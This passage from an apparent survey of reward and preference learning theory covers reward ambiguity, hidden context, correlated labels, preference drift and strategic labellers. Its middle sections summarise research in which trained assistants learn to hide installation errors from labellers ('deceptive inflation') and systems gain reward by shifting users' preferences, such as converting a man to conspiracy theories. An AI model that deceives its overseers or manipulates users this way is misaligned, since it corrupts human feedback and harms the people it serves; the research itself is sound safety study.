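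The table also assumes that the robot will act in the environment where people gave the feedback. Suppose that when the robot takes a short cut through the corridor, it arrives promptly half the time and hits the tea trolley half the time. Demonstrations reveal only the average reward for taking the short cut, say zero. Scores of +1 for arriving and −1 for colliding fit that average, but so does the reverse. In a busier building, where the robot collides nine times in ten, the short cut's average reward is −0.8 under the first pair of scores and +0.8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the chances of each outcome differ between two environments, demonstrations from the first are compatible with any average reward in the second. The result requires a reward that depends on the outcome as well as the action. Demonstrations from several buildings would reduce the ambiguity,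 and in this case having labellers compare a prompt arrival directly with a collision would remove it.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward function will be used. Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Many reward functions must have fitted those trips, but the project only had to recommend the kind of journey found in its data. Economists who modelled Danish car ownership had to resolve more of the ambiguity, because they wanted to predict what people would do under tax rates that Denmark had never tried.

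### Separating values from mistakes

These results all assume that the learner knows how a person's values turn into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents the person's values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and limitations. The learner sees the behaviour p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

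A resident who watches television until one in the morning every night may value television and be acting sensibly, or she may value sleep and be bad at going to bed. If we assume nothing about how she turns her values into actions, every reward function can be paired with some planner that produces exactly what she does. Even a complete record of what she would do in every situation would not let a robot determine what she wanted. Amin and Singh had earlier described an ambiguity that observers can resolve by watching someone act optimally in enough different environments, but doing so does not resolve this one. Whatever the robot does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes that choice at least half as bad as the worst one available.

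The obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. They then give three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The resident values nothing, and her planner is a complete list of what she does.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
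- She values avoiding exactly what she does, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits the behaviour can be run as a program that generates it, so none can be much shorter than the shortest such program. Each absurd explanation is that shortest program plus a few lines, so it is close to the minimum length, and preferring simpler explanations cannot rule it out.

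The argument also works only if the sensible explanation is longer than these. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give examples in support. A sensible explanation of the resident would have to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about what counts as irrational.

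This is the weakest part of the argument. It shows that the sensible explanation is long, but the shortest program for human behaviour may be long too, and may use something like values and plans. Similarly, a complete list of events would "explain" everything that has ever happened, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

A narrower result does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing the sign of every reward in the sensible explanation, and having the planner minimise instead of maximise, leaves the behaviour unchanged and lengthens the program by only two minus signs. If those add three bits, the usual way of turning program length into probability makes the sensible explanation eight times as likely as the reversed one. Those are poor odds for a question as basic as whether someone likes or hates what they are doing, and more observation would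 not improve them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable planning. They argue that people can understand one another because they already share such assumptions. The practical question is how accurate the assumptions have to be.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give an encouraging answer with some conditions attached. They first show that a tiny bias, placed at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe, can ruin the inference. Then they exclude such contrived cases by requiring choices to respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, as the reward for something keeps rising, an action that has started to become less likely does not become more likely again. Under this condition, called strong log-concavity,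 they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (gap between the assumed and the real planner)

where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the gap is the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If c is 1, a gap of 0.01 limits the squared error to 0.02. A somewhat better model of people therefore gives a better guarantee. In simulated tasks and with real players of a lunar landing game, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

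The theorem is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because it assumes that one reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguities in the table. The smoothness condition does not exclude the resident who tends to pick whatever she values least, since her choices respond just as smoothly to rewards, but in the opposite direction. The requirement that the assumed planner be close to the real one does exclude her, and that requirement is a normative assumption. Hong and colleagues show that an approximately correct assumption can be enough.

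A wrong assumption about how a person makes choices can mislead the learner, though. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a small reward nearby, unaware of a larger one further away. A learner that assumes ordinary noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong type of irrationality harmed learning far more than the irrationality itself did, and the irrationality sometimes helped when the learner knew its type.

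Psychology can supply some of the missing knowledge. In the experiments in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), accounting for documented biases improved reward learning even when the system detected them imperfectly. The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism, because the system may override a person's stated preferences.

Another option is to intervene. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a person who repeatedly chooses between activities and learns from how each one turns out. Suppose a resident recognises every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes. An activity that goes well 20% of the time will seem to go well 60% of the time. She will then choose exactly like an unbiased person for whom the activity really does go well 60% of the time. An observer who sees only their choices can never do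 better than guess which of them is biased.

Biechy and colleagues prove that a deliberate run of failures can reveal confirmation bias, in which people discount bad news more the surer they already are. An unbiased person gives up on the activity, while a biased person who started out confident enough carries on. The test does not detect every bias. Someone who overlooks some successes but notices every failure will respond to the run of failures as an unbiased person would. The test also requires spoiling somebody's activities on purpose, which a care home might reasonably refuse to allow.

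### Pooling people who disagree

Developers usually combine comparisons from many labellers and discard the record of who made which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any fact that affects a judgement but is missing from the training data, such as the labeller's identity, their mood, or the instructions they were following.

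Suppose a chatbot can answer plainly or with a certain style of joke. For 60% of users, the joke is worth 1 point more than the plain answer. For the other 40%, who find it hurtful, it is worth 10 points less. If everyone picks what they prefer, comparisons favour the joke by 60 to 40. After 100 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for the joke's share runs from about 50% to 70%. After 10,000, it runs from 59% to 61%, and the developers can be sure that most users prefer the joke. Yet its average effect on users is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10, or −3.4 points.

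The comparisons would look the same whether the hurt users lost 1,000 points each or half a point, though at half a point the joke would do good on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only pooled comparisons can always rank options by their average value, however many comparisons it has.

Random errors in users' choices would reveal a little about how much they care. If each user chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, those who mildly like the joke would choose it only 73% of the time and those it hurts would almost never choose it, so its share would drop to 44%. But the share would be 44% whether those it hurts lose 10 points or 100.

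With more than two options, the fitted scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each candidate by its average share of the vote against all the others. The reason is in the fitting. If labellers see every pair equally often, the scores that make the data most probable satisfy

Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = Σ (share of labellers who choose A over B)

for every option A, where both sums run over all the other options B. In words, the model predicts as many wins for each option as it actually had. The left side rises with A's score, so an option with a higher average share of wins must receive a higher score. This is the "nearest pattern" that Bradley–Terry fitting reaches when its own assumption fails, and the size of anyone's gain or loss has no place in it except through the choices.

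The Borda count also makes the result depend on which other answers are in the comparisons. If they include a rambling answer that everyone likes less than the plain one, but that the hurt users still prefer to the joke, the joke wins 60% against each rival, for an average of 60%. The plain answer wins 40% against the joke and 100% against the rambling answer, for an average of 70%. It now gets the higher score, although nobody's opinion of the joke has changed.

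Pooling is not always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted scores generally rank options by their average value if hidden context acts like random noise that affects every option in the same way, as a labeller's passing mood might. Problems arise when the context matters much more for some options than for others. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns mainly from well-off students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income families. The chatbot stops mentioning the grant, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms those who needed it.

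Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one score. One version learns a mean and a spread for each answer, and another learns a probability for each of several fixed scores. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data is affecting the judgements. Developers can then examine those answers, or train the system to prefer answers that score acceptably even near the bottom of their range.

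They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful response higher for 25% of a set of "jailbreak" prompts, written to get round a chatbot's safeguards. For the version with several fixed scores, the figure was 13% when each response was rated by the bottom 1% of its range. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the standard model. When the same model rated responses by their averages, it did worse than the standard one on the jailbreak prompts, at 32%, so the improvement came from using the bottom 1%. The new models also detected the mixture without any information about it. In the mean-and-spread version, the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores when the two sets were combined, and 77% or more when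 they were separate.

For the joke, however, the remedy would show that people disagree but not how much harm the joke does. The mean-and-spread version assumes that scores follow a bell curve, in which case an option that wins 60% of the time always has the higher mean. It would therefore estimate that the joke's average advantage is positive, when the true figure is −3.4. A cautious system would then penalize the joke because it divides people, but it could penalize information about the grant for the same reason.

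Richer feedback can remove some of this ambiguity. If people used a numerical scale consistently, ordinary regression on their ratings would recover the average score even when context is hidden. Recording who gave each label would at least show that there are two groups. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let labellers answer "incomparable" when each option is better in some respect, as when one drive is faster and the other safer. In their model, unlimited answers of this kind identify the total value of each option. With two objectives, the answers also show how the objectives conflict, but not the scale of the conflict or which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

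The figure of −3.4 also assumes that a point means the same for everyone, so that one person's loss can be set against another's gain. If a point counted seven times as much for those who enjoy the joke as for those it hurts, the average would be slightly positive. Feedback cannot settle how to weigh one person against another, however well it measures each person's preferences, because that question is partly moral.

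### Labellers who see only part of what happened

Even a single labeller with clear values can give misleading feedback about something they did not see. Suppose the robot breaks a vase while nobody is in the room. Leaving the pieces in view is worth −2 to the residents, hiding them in a cupboard is worth −3, and an unbroken vase that someone has put away is worth 0. A labeller who finds the room tidy thinks there is a 10% chance that something is broken and hidden, so the tidy room looks worth −0.3 on average. The labeller therefore rates the tidy room above one with visible pieces, and training will teach the robot to hide them. The feedback stops favouring hiding only when the labeller thinks the probability of a hidden breakage is at least two-thirds.

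Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in general in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that labellers judge each episode by its expected value, given what they saw and what they believe about the rest, while the developers fit the reward model as if labellers had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, training then favours whatever looks best to the labellers. Lang and colleagues prove that if this differs from what is best, the trained system must show at least one of two faults, compared with a system that does what is best. In "deceptive inflation", it looks better than that system partly by making labellers overestimate it more. In "overjustification", it sacrifices real value and makes labellers underestimate it less.

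Their two examples involve an assistant that installs software while a labeller reads the log. In the first, the assistant can suppress error messages. If the labeller too readily assumes that no error message means no error, the assistant learns to attempt the installation with the errors hidden. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a suspicious labeller assumes that the assistant skipped the job, so the assistant learns to print a long log that the labeller would rather not read. More suspicion discourages the first fault but encourages the second, so telling labellers to be more sceptical in general does not solve the problem.

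Developers could instead try to model what labellers believe. In four simulated cases, standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that took account of the labeller's limited view found it in three. Lang and colleagues put one of those three down to luck, because even a perfect model of the labeller's beliefs can leave the reward ambiguous. In the case of the vase, knowing the 10% figure tells the developers only that

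0.9 × (value of a vase put away) + 0.1 × (value of a hidden breakage) = −0.3

Values of 0 and −3 satisfy this, but so do −0.5 and +1.5, which would make hiding a broken vase good. In the example with the long log, the feedback does determine the values, as long as the developers know what the labeller believes. When there is no such ambiguity, small errors in the model of those beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values.

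Letting labellers see inside the cupboard before they make some of their judgements would settle the question about the vase. Showing them everything takes a lot of work, so Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few fully informed judgements with many partially informed ones. They also suggest letting labellers question the system about what it did, although nobody yet knows how to make sure its answers reflect the information it has.

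## Theory: dependent feedback and moving targets

The bounds on comparisons assume that judgements are independent and that labellers' values stay the same while developers collect data. Fifty people who label for a year are unlikely to meet either condition. One person's labels resemble each other, so the dataset holds less information than the same number of independent judgements would. Labellers' opinions also change, so some of the data goes out of date.

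### What correlated labels are worth

Suppose developers want to know how often people in general would prefer a blunt answer to a medical question over a gentle one. They pay 50 labellers to judge 2,000 pairs of answers each, which gives them 100,000 labels. Some of the 50 like bluntness more than others do, and each person's taste affects all 2,000 of their labels. The developers therefore learn a great deal about these 50 people but much less about people in general.

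Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of all the variation in the labels that comes from differences between people. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, explains how to turn it into a "design effect", the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. If each person gives m labels, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and n labels are worth

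n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The variance of a total is the sum of the labels' separate variances plus a contribution from each pair of labels that tend to vary together. Every label shares a labeller with m − 1 others, and each of those contributes ρ times the variance of one label.

If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 100.95, and the 100,000 labels estimate the population average about as precisely as 990 independent labels would. If 60% of the labels favour bluntness, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for 100,000 independent labels. Even this small correlation means that labellers' personal rates of choosing the blunt answer have a standard deviation of about 11 points. One person might choose it half the time and another 70% of the time.

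The first 100 pairs judged by each of the 50 labellers together give the equivalent of 840 independent labels, and the remaining 95,000 labels add only 150 more. However many pairs they judge, the effective sample size cannot exceed 50/0.05, or 1,000.

That ceiling limits which preferences the developers can detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a standard formula for the number of independent judgements needed. A 90% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level takes about 2.63/δ² judgements, where δ is the distance from an even split. A 52% preference needs about 6,600, which the 50 labellers can never supply. With these labellers, the developers can't reliably detect any preference closer than about 55 to 45, however many labels they collect. Close preferences are fairly common. Among pairs of models with at least 200 judgements on Chatbot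 Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers, Lee found that 17.6% were split 60 to 40 or closer.

Hiring more labellers raises the ceiling. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that another label from a current labeller may cost less than one from a new labeller, so researchers have to weigh cost against precision, preferably after a pilot study. If recruiting and training each labeller costs as much as 100 labels, the original plan costs the equivalent of 105,000 labels. For the same money, 729 people could judge 44 pairs each. They would produce only about 32,000 labels, but those would be worth about 10,200 independent ones, ten times as many as under the original plan.

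### Where the formula goes wrong

The value of 0.05 is an assumption. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among people who label for RLHF, although they often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions. At a correlation of 0.01, the 100,000 labels would be equivalent to about 4,800 independent labels, and at 0.2, to about 250. The paper also distinguishes correlation from a shift that many labellers share, such as one caused by their working conditions. A shared shift moves the average even if every label is independent, and the design effect does not correct it.

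Labellers also rarely do equal amounts of work. Anglin suggests using the average batch size for m, which is reasonable when batches are similar. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that when batch sizes differ and ρ is positive, the average understates the loss. The correct m is the sum of the squared batch sizes divided by the total number of labels. If ten of the 50 people each gave 8,000 labels and the other forty each gave 500, m would be 6,500 instead of 2,000, and the dataset would be equivalent to only about 307 independent labels. Averaging each person's labels first, then weighting the 50 people equally, avoids much of this loss and raises the equivalent to about 970.

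With few labellers, even a corrected margin of error is too narrow, because a handful of people gives a poor estimate of how much people differ. Anglin simulated 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts and checked how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. They did so 93.0% of the time after a correction for effective sample size, and 94.7% after a further correction for the number of people. The further correction lowers an effective sample of 990 to about 940 with 50 labellers, but would halve it with five.

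No correction for new people is needed when, for example, all forty residents of a care home give feedback and the robot will serve only them. Differences between residents are then part of what the robot has to learn rather than sampling error.

A dataset's effective size also depends on what is being estimated. In an experiment with documents, Noonan found that the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. If the developers asked each labeller to rate two chatbots, a stern labeller would mark both down, and the sternness would cancel in the difference between the two scores. Each weight in a reward model likewise has its own effective sample size. Noonan adds that the equivalence concerns variance in large samples, so a guarantee such as the finite-class bound may not hold if 990 is substituted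 for n.

Repeated judgments can also agree because they are correct rather than redundant. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to a language model that judges each item many times. An accurate model will repeatedly accept right answers and reject wrong ones, so the paper calculates the design effect separately for right and wrong answers. Pooling them made the verdicts of models that reason before answering look much more correlated than those of other models. The difference vanished when the paper separated right answers from wrong ones.

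A different approach is to model the labellers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the usual preference model gives every labeller the same underlying preferences, and points to methods that let preferences vary from person to person. These methods can stop a prolific labeller from dominating the result, but they add no information about people who weren't asked, so the ceiling of 1,000 would remain.

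### Old answers and recent ones

Now suppose that the residents' tastes are slowly changing. Last week's answers describe them well but are few, while the past year's answers are plentiful but partly describe people who no longer think that way. A simple approach is to train on the most recent W answers and ignore the rest. An illustrative model of the error is

error = √(d/W) + vW

where d measures how complex the rule is and v is how far the target moves per answer. The first term is the familiar sampling error, and the second is the error from stale answers. This simplifies a result that Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) describe in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, with every unknown constant set to 1, so the numbers show the trade-off and do not predict the error of any real system. With d = 8 and v = 0.0001:

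| Answers in the window | Error from having few answers | Error from stale answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.283 | 0.010 | 0.293 |
| 585 | 0.117 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| 2,000 | 0.063 | 0.200 | 0.263 |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 1.000 | 1.028 |

The best window is about 585 answers, and the error never falls below about 0.175, even if the developers have kept millions. Applying the i.i.d. formula to all 10,000 answers would give an estimated error of only 0.028.

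The lowest achievable error is 3(dv/4)^(1/3), so halving it requires drift that is eight times slower. Developers cannot slow the residents' drift, but they can collect answers faster, so that less changes between one answer and the next. Ten times as many answers a month would cut v to 0.00001 and the lowest error to about 0.081. Correlation between answers with a design effect of 10 is equivalent to raising d from 8 to 80, which, at the original v, raises the lowest error to about 0.38.

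Mazzetto and Upfal report that the best possible error for yes-or-no rules grows as (νΔ)^(1/3), so a better method would not remove the cube root. Here ν is the class's VC dimension (a measure of its complexity that also works for infinite classes) and Δ is an upper limit on the drift per step. Their own contribution is a way to choose the window without knowing Δ. The algorithm starts with the latest answer and doubles the window until the larger and smaller samples give results that differ by more than chance would explain. The resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would have given, but the factor may be large, since the proof multiplies the sampling error by 21.

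The method requires independent answers and does not distinguish between reasons for a change in the answers. If different residents answer in March than in January, the algorithm will treat the change of labellers as drift and discard January's answers, even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Discounting old comparisons

A window gives each answer full weight until it drops out, whereas *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) reduces the weight of each comparison gradually. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO) by multiplying a comparison's contribution by γ for every time step since the comparison was made. With γ at 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 13.5 steps, and 100 steps of data count about as much as 20 steps of fresh data.

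They prove that the trained model's shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for methods that assume fixed preferences. Halving the shortfall therefore takes sixteen times as much data instead of four. The proof covers a simplified class of models and requires comparisons from every time step and a known limit on the total drift. If preferences keep moving at a steady rate, the total drift grows with the dataset and the bound stops shrinking, much as the error in the window model reaches a floor.

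For the tests, Son and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on data with simulated drift. In one set, the preferences shifted gradually from those of US survey respondents to those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method ordered more than 60% of test pairs correctly, against about 55% for ordinary DPO; guessing would get 50%. Writing the date into the prompt, so that the model could infer the trend, made little difference.

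Another set used two automatic reward models as labellers, switching from one to the other partway through. When the models disagreed on nearly every comparison and the change came late, discounting improved accuracy by up to 20 points. When they disagreed on 70% of comparisons or fewer, the two methods did about equally well. Discounting also did no harm when preferences stayed fixed. In a third set, however, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change, which real developers would seldom know.

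The simulated labellers had firm opinions that moved in one direction. Real people give inconsistent answers to the same moral question at different times, and some of that inconsistency is label noise around a stable view. When the view is stable, old answers are as good as new ones, and discounting them wastes data. Discounting is particularly risky for rare situations. If the residents last showed the robot what to do in a fire drill 100 steps ago, a γ of 0.95 leaves that lesson with 0.6% of its original weight, even though the rule for fires has not changed.

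### Several sources that are each slightly wrong

Developers often hope to cancel out individual quirks by collecting labels from many sources, including other AI models. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out how far this can succeed. In each of K rounds, a system acts, and M sources each say whether they prefer the result to that of a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer it with some probability. Each source has its own probability, and its deviations from the ideal add up to at most ω over all the rounds. The regret is the total amount by which the system's chance of winning these comparisons falls short of the best achievable. If the system already knows how its actions affect the world, then apart from constants, logarithms and the number of features, their algorithm guarantees

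regret ≤ √(K/M) + ω

With 10,000 rounds and sources that are off by one percentage point on average, ω is 100. The regret is then 100 + 100 with one source, 20 + 100 with 25 sources, and 10 + 100 with 100 sources. Adding sources reduces only the first term.

Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a term of this size. Suppose one action would beat the reference 51% of the time and another 50%. If every source answers at random, each is off by at most one percentage point, but the labels contain no information about which action is better. A learner that guesses will be wrong half the time and lose about 50 over the 10,000 rounds.

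Ignoring the deviations can be far worse. A standard method that pools all the labels and allows only for random noise can have a regret of around ω√K, which in this example equals the maximum of 10,000. A biased label does the most damage when few other labels concern the same behaviour, as with the single comparison about entering a bedroom. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to comparisons in regions where its estimates are still uncertain.

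The guarantee needs an upper limit on ω, which developers would have to guess, and it provides almost no assurance if the guess is too low. Within that limit, it covers deviations from any cause, including deliberate misreporting by labellers. But it requires the sources' random errors to be independent within each round. If those errors had a correlation of 0.05, a hundred sources would be as informative as about 17 independent ones. The guarantee also treats every disagreement as a departure from one ideal judge. When residents want different things from the television, no such judge exists, and ω measures the distance from a standard that somebody else picked.

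### When the system changes the people it learns from

So far the target has moved by itself, but a deployed system can also move it. Suppose residents get used to noise, so that the television volume they prefer is always 20 plus half the volume they last heard. In a quiet home they ask for 20. The robot learns this and sets the volume to 20, after which they prefer 30. When it raises the volume to 30, they prefer 35. Retraining settles at 40, where the residents' feedback matches what the robot does. Computer scientists call this performative prediction, because acting on a prediction changes the thing predicted. If each extra point of volume raised the preferred volume by more than a point, retraining would never settle. More feedback would make the estimate at each step more precise, but would not show whether 40 is better for the residents than 20.

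This robot only follows preferences as they shift, but a system that plans ahead may gain more reward by shifting them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a "dynamic-reward" decision process. An ordinary decision process has states, actions and a single reward function. Theirs adds the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge events. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

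In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each further exposure at +100. Three exposures total +100, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's scores as they occur will convert him. Before he is converted, Bob wants the system never to show him the theories, but afterwards he wants it always to, so no behaviour is best by both standards.

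Developers therefore have to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, about everything | The system can do anything that wins later approval |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in old preferences, and can still change people |
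| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | Rules out good influence, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the present step only | Favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
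| Privileged reward | One reward function that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change people |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

Judging a system by the person's initial preferences can fail, even though it looks safest because the system gains nothing by making Bob want something new. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. Retraining on fresh feedback may not fix lock-in either, because once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he will use his new feedback to ask for more of them.

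ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows the system to influence someone only if every version of that person would judge the result at least as good as having no system. Among the behaviours that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This permits a language tutor whom the pupil welcomes both before and after the lessons, but it permits nothing in Bob's case, because his present self vetoes the conversion. All the rules in the table face the same conflict. When a person's possible selves disagree, a rule that lets one overrule another can permit influence that the other would reject, while a rule that gives every self a veto permits little.

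Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve this problem. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation and gives the system less reason to accept a loss now for approval later. But clickbait earns reward immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead accounts for the trust lost as a result. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple case where a person has two possible selves and cannot change back, real-time reward favours influence at a long enough horizon whenever the changed person would be easier to satisfy on average.

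They liken standard RLHF for language models to final reward, since labellers judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may already have flattered or persuaded them. They also class it as myopic reward, because training usually concerns one reply at a time. The comparison with final reward seems strongest where the answer supplies the facts the labeller uses to judge it.

The examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each notion can fail, not how often it would. They also assume a baseline in which the system does nothing, which is hard to define for a chatbot that someone consults every day. But the analysis also assumes that the system knows perfectly every reward function a person might come to have and how its actions would change them, so the difficulty does not come from a shortage of feedback. The scores also don't determine which influence is acceptable. If the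 conspiracy theories were replaced with an exercise class that Bob dreads until he has tried it, and every score stayed the same, many people would want the system to enrol him.

Feedback from people who have not used the system can help with part of the problem. A care home could leave the robot out of one wing and ask the residents there what television volume they prefer. If they still preferred 20 while everyone else had moved to 40, the home would know that the robot had caused the change, and the residents could then discuss whether they minded.

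## Theory: labellers who misreport and labellers who teach

A resident who knows that the robot learns from her reactions may choose them to influence what it learns. Her feedback is then no longer a random sample of what she thinks. If she wants more sport on television, she may complain about music that doesn't bother her, and such complaints can mislead the robot no matter how many it collects. If she wants the robot to learn a rule quickly, she may show it the few cases that make the rule clear, and two well-chosen examples can replace several hundred.

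### How a labeller gains by exaggerating

Suppose the robot can schedule either an hour of sport followed by an hour of music, or an hour and a half of sport alone. Ann gets one point from each hour of sport and none from music, while Ben gets one point from each hour of music and none from sport. The mixed evening is worth 1 point to each of them, and the sports evening is worth 1.5 to Ann and nothing to Ben. If both report honestly and the robot adds up their points, it picks the mixed evening, by 2 points to 1.5. If Ann pretends that she loses a point for each hour of music, the reported total for the mixed evening falls to 1. The robot then picks the sports evening, and Ann gets 1.5 points instead of 1.

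*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses an example of this form to show that labellers can gain by lying under existing methods of combining their feedback. In the paper's set-up, each of k labellers judges n pairs of options. Honest choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, and the goal is to find the behaviour with the highest average reward across labellers. A labeller misreports by picking a false set of weights and answering every question as if those weights were her own. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can raise her own expected reward this way, whatever the others do.

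One labeller who lies can greatly reduce the total benefit. Suppose 39 residents would each gain a point if the robot read aloud in the lounge, and a fortieth would gain a tenth of a point if it tidied her shelf instead. The robot hums while it tidies, but nobody cares whether it hums. If the fortieth resident claims the humming is worth 40 points to her, the robot tidies her shelf, and the total benefit falls from 39 points to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case like this for any number of labellers, assuming unlimited data. More labels would only give the robot a more exact estimate of the false weights.

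The example depends on one person claiming a preference as strong as everybody else's combined. The Bradley–Terry model makes that easy because it infers strength from consistency. If a resident with a one-point preference picks her favourite every time, instead of the 73% of the time she would if she answered honestly, her fitted score rises to whatever limit the developers have set. A low limit would contain the damage, but it would also understate the preferences of people who do feel strongly.

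Pooling everyone's labels doesn't remove the problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that pooled comparisons implicitly use a Borda count, which gives labellers a reason to misreport once they understand it. In the earlier chatbot example, the joke won 60% of its comparisons and the plain answer won 70%, because everyone preferred the plain answer to the rambling one. If just over a third of the labellers who preferred the joke claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the plain one, the plain answer's average would drop below 60% and the joke would score highest.

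### What it costs to rule out lying

Kleine Buening and colleagues study training methods under which no labeller ever gains by lying. They prove that with k labellers, any such method loses, in the worst case, at least (k − 1)/k of the best achievable reward. That is half with two labellers and 97.5% with forty. The bound does not depend on the number of labels, so collecting more cannot lower it.

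The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections from the 1970s. The theorem applies to voting rules that always pick a single winner and under which at least three candidates could win. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favourite always wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any election into a learning problem. Each candidate becomes an action with its own feature, and each voter becomes a labeller who scores her favourite at 1, her second choice slightly below 1, and everything else close to 0. A training method that picks an action from these labellers' data is then also a voting rule, and if no labeller can gain by misreporting, no voter can either. A method with this property must therefore either always follow the same labeller or only ever choose between the same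 two actions.

Obeying one labeller can go badly. Suppose the robot always plays Ann's favourite film, which the other 39 residents put last, and her close second choice is everyone else's favourite. Her favourite scores about 1 in total, while her second choice would have scored about 40. A method that only ever plays one of two films can do even worse, because the residents may all want something else. Picking a resident to obey at random doesn't help either. If all forty have different favourites but share the same close second choice, any favourite scores about 1 and the shared choice about 40.

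These are worst cases, and they require that labellers could have any preferences at all, but some preferences are more orderly. Suppose five residents want the television volume at 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40. If the robot uses the average, 23, the resident who wants 30 can get it by asking for 65. If it uses the median, 20, she can't raise it, because her honest request is already above it. She could only lower it, by asking for less than 20. As long as everyone prefers volumes closer to their own ideal, nobody gains by lying when the robot uses the median.

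### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to many features at once. Their method fits each labeller's weights separately and takes the median of each weight across labellers. Since the weights are uncertain, many medians are possible, and the method treats them pessimistically, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's learner does.

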